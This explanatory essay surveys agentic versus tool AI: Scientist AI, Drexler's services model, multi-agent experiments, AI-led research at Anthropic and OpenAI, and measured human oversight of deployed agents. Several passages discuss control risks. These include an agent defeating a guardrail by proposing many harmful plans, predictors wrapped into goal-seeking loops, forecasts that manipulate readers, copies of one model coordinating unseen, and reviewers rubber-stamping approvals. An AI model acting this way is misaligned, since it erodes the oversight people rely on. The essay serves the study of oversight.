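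Epoch AI advises caution in reading the chart, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and there were few data points. Better RL methods have probably improved the return since then. The chart still supports Gwern's point that a model that can decide to keep working gets more answers right, and such a model can remain a tool. The extra thinking is also becoming more efficient. Reaching a score of 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

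Looking things up helps too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions that specialists wrote across many academic subjects. Two developers have reported scores for the same model with and without tools:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 points |

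Google's tools were web search and a computer for running code. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the questions are public, so some of the gain may come from finding discussions of them online. Most of the gain is probably still real, because a model without tools is weak at exact calculation and obscure facts. In both cases the model's final step was only to display an answer.

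Gwern's second argument therefore held in part. Systems answer questions better when they can choose what to compute and what to look up. None of these experiments tested whether a model becomes more intelligent when it can also act on the outside world. Even where that ability should help, as in a series of chemistry experiments, a system that waited for a person's approval would mainly lose time, a disadvantage already covered by Gwern's economic argument.

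### Scientist AI

If much of the benefit of acting comes without power over the world, how far could developers go without granting that power? In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

A language model learns to continue text as people would, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did. If a hundred forum posts recommend the same wrong repair, a language model may repeat it, while Scientist AI should weigh whether the repair works or the posters copied one another.

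It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the sum over all the theories. Nobody can list every theory, so the designers would train neural networks to approximate the sum.

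The averaging matters most when the system works as a guardrail, which is one of its proposed uses. Suppose an agent tries to deploy a patch to the shop. The leading theory, at 97% probability, is that the patch is sound and has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. Another, at 3% probability, is that it exposes customers' card details, which would make the chance of serious harm 90%. The overall chance of serious harm is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.9, or about 2.8%. If the shop blocks anything above 1%, the patch does not go out. A system that used only the leading theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and let the patch through.

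Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety. The system would have no goals of its own and could act only by answering questions. It resembles Karnofsky's tool, but its designers chose it for safety and did not expect the industry to build it by default. They proposed it as an alternative to the path the leading companies were already taking.

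The 2025 paper is a plan and does not test a working system against agents, so its claim that such a system could be both safe and highly useful depends on argument. The results on RL and tools give the claim some indirect support, because they suggest that a system limited to computing and looking things up would not be badly handicapped as a source of answers. But the best question-answering models learned from RL, so a developer who avoids training by reward to keep a model from developing goals may need another way to make it as reliable.

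Other current proposals give up less. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. His term is broader than Karnofsky's, since a self-driving taxi could qualify by being narrow. A general assistant could qualify by leaving decisions to people.

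Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow with the control that people hand over. They objected most to systems that write and run their own code without fixed limits. They accepted agents with partial autonomy, so their proposal would allow a repair agent that asks a programmer before it deploys a fix. The programmer has to take time to answer, but the experiments on ability have measured few other drawbacks.

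### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that somebody could make it into an agent with very little work, using the kind of loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky. Given a goal *G*, such as higher profits for the shop, the loop would carry out whichever action has the highest

P(*G* | action, data).

A better predictor inside would make the loop more dangerous. The system's lack of goals gives no protection, because the user supplies the goal.

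Defenders can reply that the danger then comes from the people who write the loop, and that a developer can control who has access. An AI with no goals of its own at least won't write the loop for its own purposes. This is an advantage over an agent that might resist correction, but safety then depends on law, security and the restraint of competitors. Controlling access offers little protection once a copy of the model is public.

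Another reply, based on AutoGPT's failures, is that a wrapped Scientist AI might perform worse than an agent trained on the results of its own actions. That would make the wrapper less worrying, but it would also make Scientist AI less attractive to a company that wants work done. Any such gap may be temporary. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of an RL model's advantage by changing one fragment in 25, so a strong predictor may lack only a small part of what an agent needs.

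Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor as a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway. The same probabilities that could be used to choose a harmful action can be used to block it. An automatic guardrail also works quickly, so it avoids much of the delay of human approval. But an agent can try again after being blocked. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and an agent proposes 1,000 different harmful plans with independent chances of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Stopping the agent after its first few blocked plans would greatly reduce this risk. The guardrail must also be able to interpret the agent's plans, so it probably has to be about as capable as the agent.

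Another worry is that a non-agentic AI could develop goals that nobody gave it. Gwern considered the danger of planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on prediction, proved able to imitate agents. Scientist AI would also have to model people's plans to explain their behaviour. The simulator view offers a partial answer, that the goals belong to the people the model simulates, but it is harder to be confident of this when the model can reason about its own effect on the world.

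A prediction can affect events because people read it. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system scored on accuracy could learn to favour such forecasts even if nobody gave it a goal. Stuart Armstrong has proposed scoring such a system only when nobody reads its answer, so that influencing readers cannot improve its score. The system could then learn only from questions whose answers become known without anyone having used the forecast.

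## Are today's agents modular services or single general models?

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would be separate from the agent it checks. Eric Drexler had recommended such separation for advanced AI in general. He expected developers to achieve broad ability by combining focused components, and he thought AI research could be automated without agents. Enough agent products now exist to test both claims, and Drexler has published assessments of how his claims fared.

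### Inside an agent product

An agent product in 2026 usually consists of one general model, a scaffold and tools, often with sub-agents. The model does nearly all the work that needs judgement. It interprets the request, plans, writes code, reads the results and decides when the job is finished.

Many of the tools now connect through shared protocols. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted in 2025. A company that wants agents to use its software writes a small program, called a server, that lists what the software can do, with a name, a plain description and the required inputs for each entry. The scaffold fetches the list and puts it in the model's context window. If the online shop's payment company runs such a server, the agent investigating the double tax charge can look up what a customer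 paid.

Without a shared protocol, connecting 5 agent products to 40 programs would take 5 × 40 = 200 separate connectors. With one, each product and program would implement the protocol once, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45 implementations.

Drexler defined services as tasks performed for a client, and these tools fit that definition. The way some scaffolds choose among them has also begun to resemble his proposal for matching requests to services. These scaffolds search the tool descriptions and load only the few that suit the request, because loading all of them can fill much of the context window. For example, 200 descriptions of 500 tokens each would take up half of a 200,000-token window.

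Most of the tools that today's agents use are ordinary software, such as databases and search engines, and contain no AI. Biomni, which a Stanford group presented in 2025, is one of the systems closest to Drexler's picture of AI services. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a language model that directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain vision or language models of their own. Even so, Biomni could lose any one tool and keep its other abilities, but it could not interpret a biologist's question or choose a tool without the language model.

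Sub-agents look more like Drexler's components, since each has its own assignment. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a 2026 newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parallel sub-agents among the features of the model Claude Fable 5. A sub-agent is often another copy of the same model, and sometimes a smaller model from the same company. A programmer can call one copy the tester and another the security reviewer, but the only difference between them may be a paragraph of instructions. The assignments are separate and people can inspect them, as Drexler wanted, but the skills all come from the same model or company.

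### What Drexler granted in 2023

Drexler had not foreseen this. His report came out a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early language model that wrote fluent text. In 2023 he went back through the report section by section.

In 2019 Drexler argued that a system able to do everything would be more complex than a set of services. He later wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that a single general technology could provide many different services. He granted that language models undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He expected that someone would probably build them, but still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer.

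Drexler revised his model in 2023 by arguing that general ability makes specialisation easier. A prompt or some extra training can turn the same language model into a translator or a bug-fixer, and it can do one narrow job at a time however much it knows. This describes well how companies use models, but it concedes much of the original claim, because each service can now contain most of the broad ability that the 2019 version assigned to the collection of services.

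Drexler thought extensive RL was less of a worry because models were acquiring knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action. That reassurance has held up poorly, since developers have increased RL enormously. At Cursor, the training added to a pretrained model came to outweigh the pretraining.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, reached a similar conclusion in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He had read Drexler's report as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. That made sense when training took little compute, but it is very wasteful if each model needs 10²⁵ calculations to perform adequately. A thousand such models would take 10²⁸ calculations. One general model plus a thousand rounds of fine-tuning, each using 1% as many calculations as the original training, would take 1.1 × 10²⁶, about 90 times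 less. Barnett saw this as an update to the services model, not a refutation.

A commenter on Barnett's post thought Drexler's modular picture had fared even worse. Every copy of ChatGPT had the same memories and roughly the same values, the commenter argued, and all the copies changed together whenever OpenAI upgraded the model. Drexler had described a modular world, but "instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models." Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies did not act together as one entity. He added that human assistants are also general, yet people still divide their labour.

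They discussed betting on which way the trend would go and checking again in two years. The commenter has done better on products, since the leading companies each sell a few very general models and have turned them into agents. Barnett's reply still holds for the typical job, which a person assigns and which ends. The commenter's inference that concentration in a few companies counts against Drexler is weaker, because Drexler's model concerned how systems divide work and doesn't require many companies. Another reader recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services being on one floor of the building that houses DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

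The sameness of the copies matters more for safety, because Drexler relied on diverse critics to catch bad proposals. Suppose four critics check a repair to the checkout and each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all four miss the same fault only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. But if they are copies of one model, and half of their misses come from a blind spot that all copies share, about 10% of faults get past them, which is only half as many as would get past a single critic. *Orchestrating Intelligence* recommends using models from different developers, which would do better, although models trained on much the same text probably share some blind spots too. Copies are also more likely than independent critics to coordinate in ways nobody planned.

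### One agent or several?

Even if the components are copies, dividing a job among them might still work better than giving it all to one agent. In June 2025 Anthropic described a multi-agent research system in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 planned the search and assigned work to sub-agents running in parallel on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system found the answer by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

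The team also used far more text. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens, or fragments of text, as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from reading more. Adding sub-agents is one way to use more tokens, because each starts with an empty context window, but a single agent with a larger token budget might have closed part of the gap. Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

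In December 2025, researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a fairer comparison, giving every arrangement the same tools and token budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, agents under a coordinator, agents that exchanged messages directly, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 combinations across three families of models and four sets of tasks.

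| Task | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which splits into separate questions | 80.9% better with a coordinator |
| Browsing the web for answers | 9.2% better with direct messages, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Planning where each step depends on the last | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

Coordination overhead explains the planning result. Suppose four agents share a budget of 200 steps and use a quarter of them to write and read messages, leaving 150 for the work itself. That may be worthwhile on financial questions, because the agents can work in parallel on revenue, costs and debt. But when each step of a plan depends on the last, three of the agents have nothing useful to do while the fourth works, and each message may leave out something that a later step needs.

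In the Google and MIT experiments, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator, which could catch some errors before combining the results. Using a team helped little or made results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds up, teams will become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve, though people will presumably also give the models harder tasks.

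Companies that run many agents seem to have learned similar lessons by trial and error. Personal Learnings' *Reading Room*, an annotated reading list, summarises one engineer's field notes on Cursor, which ran hundreds of agents, and on Gas Town, programmer Steve Yegge's system, which directed 20 to 30. Both had settled on simple agents, carefully directed in a strict two-level hierarchy. Both also treated the end of an agent's run as useful, perhaps because a new agent starts with an uncluttered context window.

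These experiments support part of Ngo's objection, that many complex jobs don't divide neatly. His example, writing an essay, resembles the planning tasks more than the financial ones. The experiments also support Drexler's view that many valuable jobs do divide. Neither tested Drexler's larger claim, because every agent in both ran on a general model. A test of the 2019 report would have to compare a team of separately trained specialists with one generalist at the same cost.

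One reader of Drexler's 2023 review preferred single agents for their speed, arguing that in a conflict, a system that holds all the information and makes the decisions itself will react sooner than a group of systems that pass messages to each other. This resembles Gwern's point about waiting for people, except that the delay comes from other machines. Another reader replied that military officers would rather have a swarm of cheap drones than the smartest possible robot dog. Both could be right, since a swarm is easy to replace and a single planner is easy to keep consistent.

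### The economic case for specialists

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler argued that economics would eventually favour specialised models. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters, *P*, multiplied by the amount of training text, *T*. Developers get the best results by increasing *T* in proportion to *P*, so the computing needed grows with *P*². A model a tenth of the size therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing, and the computing used to train one very large model could train many small ones instead.

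| Number of models | Parameters in each | Total parameters | Total training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 unit |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 units |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 units |

Every row takes the same amount of computing to train. Drexler concluded that the small models could together hold 10 to 100 times as much information as a single large model and produce 10 to 100 times as much text per dollar. A large model would interpret the request, keep track of the context and delegate the parts, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty".

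The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, shows that the 10,000 small models need 100 times as much text as the large one. If they all train on the same general text, they learn much the same things, and their combined knowledge doesn't amount to 50 trillion parameters' worth. If they train on different text, somebody has to find or produce it for 10,000 specialities. Drexler acknowledged a version of this problem. He wrote that specialising a model takes people who know the field and can choose the training data and judge the results, and that those people work in hospitals and universities more than in AI companies. He expected AI assistants to remove this barrier by guiding cardiologists, for example, through making a cardiology model. Fine-tuning a model that already has general knowledge reduces the amount of text needed, but then each specialist is a variation on a general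 model that has to be built first.

Specialised models are still common where the input or output isn't mainly text, or where speed matters. In 2025, Drexler put typical sizes at up to about 2 billion parameters for vision and speech recognition, 10 billion for image generation and 0.1 billion for controlling robots, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions or even trillions. He also cited ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that does well at chemistry. Cursor's Composer models specialise in programming, though Cursor made Composer 2.5 by training a general model further. Claude Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, separate models that check for dangerous requests. A shop might use a small fraud detector on every payment because a large model would be too slow and expensive.

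Specialised models are therefore important but subordinate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and several co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the field should turn towards specialisation, because even human intelligence is less general than people suppose. Their advice may be sound, but the fact that they felt it was needed suggests that the leading companies have not been specialising.

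Drexler's evidence that industry was already changing course was thin. To show that systems coordinating several models were spreading, *Orchestrating Intelligence* relies on a paragraph that Claude condensed from another AI system's report on more than 100 sources. Drexler printed the paragraph in a footnote, disclosed that he had not verified it, and asked readers not to cite its details as facts. He defended it as a signal that was noisy but consistent in direction. He was right about the direction, since companies later built scaffolds that direct many agents. But the paragraph can't establish that specialists were replacing general models, and the products of 2026 mostly use copies of general models instead.

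### "A pool of resources, not a creature"

By 2026 Drexler was stating the claim more broadly, writing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the essay in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). Drexler compared the use of these systems with the way institutions manage large projects. In his account, several models propose competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, monitors report problems, and no single agent controls the whole.

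Almost any agent product is compound in this sense, because a model needs a scaffold and tools to act. The claim is therefore true, but much weaker than the 2019 report's claim that components would have focused skills of their own. A product in which one general model plans, writes, tests and criticises would fit the newer claim but count against the older one.

Clark nonetheless credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services and not as an inscrutable independent agent. An experience Clark describes in the same newsletter fits that prediction less well. For years he had tried to get Claude to collect his old articles and build a search system for them, and each time something went wrong. Then Claude Cowork did the whole job in under an hour, including copying the site, installing the software and making an interface. A year earlier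 Claude could do such things separately but could not chain them together. The progress came from one agent being able to do a whole job, although Clark still set the job and it had a defined end. He next plans to build "lieutenant" agents that assign work while he sleeps, which would add another level to the hierarchy.

In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, offers a more careful defence. He reads Drexler as saying that agents are possible but that AI's largest effects need not depend on them. He also notes that Drexler says little about some questions, including when people would want agents even if other powerful systems were available, and what to make of the trend towards very big models that only a few companies can afford. The demand for agents and the trend towards very big models are the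 two developments that have fitted the 2019 report worst.

Cotton-Barratt adds that Drexler's recent writing is meant to make readers aware of what people could build, and is neither a straight prediction nor quite a prescription. If so, the products of 2026 can neither refute nor confirm it. But Drexler himself claims in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that he "anticipated this architectural evolution" in 2019, while admitting that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become.

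In the LessWrong discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a less sympathetic reader called a recent overview by Drexler "pretty seriously unreadable" and complained that its metaphors explained nothing mechanistically. The complaint is partly fair here, because a word like "orchestration" can describe either a group of specialized systems or one model exchanging messages with copies of itself.

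The forecast about composition was partly right. Developers do build agents from parts with visible roles, and they split jobs among sub-agents when the jobs divide easily. But the agents' broad ability came from pretraining and further training single general models, not from combining narrow abilities. Better scaffolds and larger teams of agents have so far built on that ability.

### Who does the AI research?

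Drexler's other architectural claim was that progress in AI would come from automating one research task after another, without any system having to rewrite itself. In the summary of the 2019 report, he called agents a class of products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

Drexler still holds to this account. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* starts with an older example of automation. Researchers used to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting each new kind of network, until programs such as Theano automated this work and opened the field to many more people. Software that chooses training settings intelligently can now cut the number of trial runs by a factor of ten or more compared with a simple search. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and people connect the steps. None of these programs is an agent in the full sense, so a route of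 the kind he described did exist.

But language-model agents have since taken over much of the work between those steps. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a model that had been "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. The model didn't rewrite its own weights. People used one version to help make the next, as Drexler expected, but the version they used was an agent.

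Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that "we are not there yet" on full self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with about 30,000 agents working at once on one platform.

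Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change. If Claude's part in many projects grew gradually, the index would still jump if a lot of them passed the line between helping and leading in the same few months. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR doubted that staff surveys give well-calibrated answers about AI's contribution, which is a reason to discount a company's figures. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A share still far below 100% is therefore not necessarily reassuring.

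In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour day. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

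OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of work, using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the text was code. By August all the categories had grown, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text. But the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the project's code ten thousand lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence, if one trusts the company.

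Researchers also had to intervene at least once in over half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as a parallel layer of labour that does bounded pieces of work while people decide what needs doing, and warns that 3.1 workdays of agent time do not replace 3.1 researchers. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. Some of the evidence, such as the intervention rate, is more believable than the headline because it runs against the company's interest.

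One experiment at Anthropic comes closer to research from start to finish. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23%. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The measure is

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

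where *w* is the weak supervisor's score, *c* is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers, and *s* is what it scores with the new method. If *w* were 60 and *c* were 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents used 800 hours between them and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. This is impressive, but a program could compute the score for every attempt, so the agents could try many ideas and keep what worked. Much research lacks such a score.

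According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited Amdahl's law after finding that human review became the constraint once Claude wrote most of the code. Drexler had predicted that people could set the aims of basic research and monitor its products without slowing it much. That apparently isn't true when monitoring means reading all the code.

His claim that agents would be products and not development tools was wrong, and the companies that sell agents were the first to use them as development tools. His related claim that AI research could be automated without agents cannot yet be judged, because no company has fully automated it by any method, and those trying to do so have chosen agents. His view that AI could improve without a system that rewrites itself has held up so far. Anthropic and OpenAI improve their models using many agents, ordinary programs and people, and staff decide to start the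 training run that produces each new model.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which draws on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that OpenAI plans to build it as a multi-agent system. Such a system could have the many-part architecture Drexler recommended but lack the human direction he relied on to keep research under control.

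## How much do deployed agents do without a person?

Drexler's argument relies on people continuing to direct automated research, which requires them to stay involved as agents become more capable. Capability tests don't measure whether people stay involved. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about five hours, but a programmer using that model may still step in every minute. Researchers have begun to measure what people let agents do in practice.

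### How long agents work between check-ins

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of records. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own product, but when other companies build Claude into their agents, it sees only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

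A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

Among 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software, 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when they didn't. At least 27% of the calls therefore had no visible human involvement, although a customer may have checked the finished work later.

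Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A 300-step job would include two or three of these if they were spread evenly, but they surely aren't. An agent that answers customers may send hundreds of emails, while one that edits code may do nothing irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a change.

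People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If caution alone decided how closely people watch agents, they would probably be more involved in the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, also take on harder tasks.

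Companies that build agents for their own staff and customers keep most of them under close control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They analysed the 86 responses about agents in service or in a pilot, 60 of which gave the number of steps the agent took before a person intervened. That number was at most 10 in 68% of the 60 responses and fewer than five in 47%.

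In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the order of work in advance. For example, one agent helps doctors get an insurer's approval for treatment by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifying risks, in that order. It decides how to do each step but not which steps to do. Agents like this look a lot like Drexler's bounded services. Only one team let its agent explore freely, on isolated machines with strict automatic checks.

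Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and advertised the survey at events for people who build agents. They present the results as evidence of how such teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

### Products that run without approval

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much autonomy 30 general-purpose products permitted at the end of 2025. It used a five-level scale, in which the user directs the work at level 1 and only observes it at level 5.

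| Type of product | Number | Typical levels | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Usually responds after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Gives the task, and may have to confirm a login or payment |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during set-up, 3 to 5 once deployed | Chooses the triggers and limits beforehand |

Six of the products can start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and finish without anyone involved. Perplexity's browser, Comet, works by itself once it has a task, whereas ChatGPT agent asks the user before it pays for anything. Four products could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them.

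Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so some agents may have stop buttons that the documents don't mention. They also left out agents built for a single field, which companies often restrict most. Their index shows how much freedom a buyer can give an agent, but many companies choose to give little, according to the survey by Pan and colleagues.

### For whom is autonomy rising?

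The median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and has since fallen somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

More experienced users also give the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start.

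Average autonomy can stay level while individual users grant more of it, if new users who grant less keep joining. Suppose experienced users approve everything in advance in 40% of sessions and new users in 20%. If new users' share of sessions grows from half to three quarters, the average falls from 30% to 25%, though nobody has become more cautious. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which may be one reason the longest turns became shorter.

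Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Autonomy was therefore rising for experienced programmers and inside at least one AI company, but stayed roughly level for the typical session. The survey of other businesses covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

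### Why people let agents do less than they can

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points to the gap between METR's five-hour estimate and the 42 minutes that the longest turns last in Anthropic's own data. But it warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a task takes a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent works.

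METR's figure is also based on a 50% success rate, which may be too low for some work. If success falls with task length as in METR's curve with *k* = 1, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on 90% of 33-minute tasks, 95% of 16-minute tasks and 99% of three-minute tasks. A company that needs 95% reliability would have good reason to give such an agent only short jobs, unless it can catch the failures cheaply.

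In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. Teams often dealt with unreliability by restricting what the agent could do. For example, one company's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for an engineer, who decides what to change.

Checking is easy when a program can do it, as with the shop's checkout, but an insurance agent's mistake may come to light only when an insurer refuses to pay. If checking a contract takes a lawyer as long as drafting it, an agent that drafts contracts saves no time until the firm is willing to skip the check. The firm may therefore use agents very little for years and then suddenly give them a lot of freedom. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance than in software for much the same reason.

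The evidence on liability is less direct. The interviewed teams put the tightest limits on agents that deal with outsiders, including required approval at critical steps. About half of the surveyed agents serve employees, and interviewees said they started with internal users partly because mistakes there do less damage. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business sets up an agent on another company's platform, the platform's owner can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model. A business that might have to pay for a mistake it couldn't foresee has a reason to keep a person approving its agent's actions, even if that person rarely finds anything wrong.

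Approving every action also has drawbacks. Claude Code asks before each action by default, so approving a 40-action repair at ten seconds per prompt takes almost seven minutes. If one action in 500 is harmful, the programmer approves 499 harmless ones for each one worth refusing, and may stop reading the prompts carefully. Gwern's drone crews, who approved decisions without scrutiny, had the same problem. The Claude Code figures show that many users turn the prompts off, but not how carefully the others read them.

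Experienced users do interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The interpretation is plausible, though Anthropic earns more when agents run longer. A user who has approved everything in advance can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

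### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, a project he would not otherwise have attempted. Bun, which he created, is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs that people download over 22 million times a month. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing when code released the same memory twice. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate them. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's agent, with early access to the model Claude Fable 5.

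Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the old program's structure. He and Claude spent about three hours working out rules for the translation, which Claude wrote up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He then ran about 50 workflows, most of which followed the same loop. One copy of Claude wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the code changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

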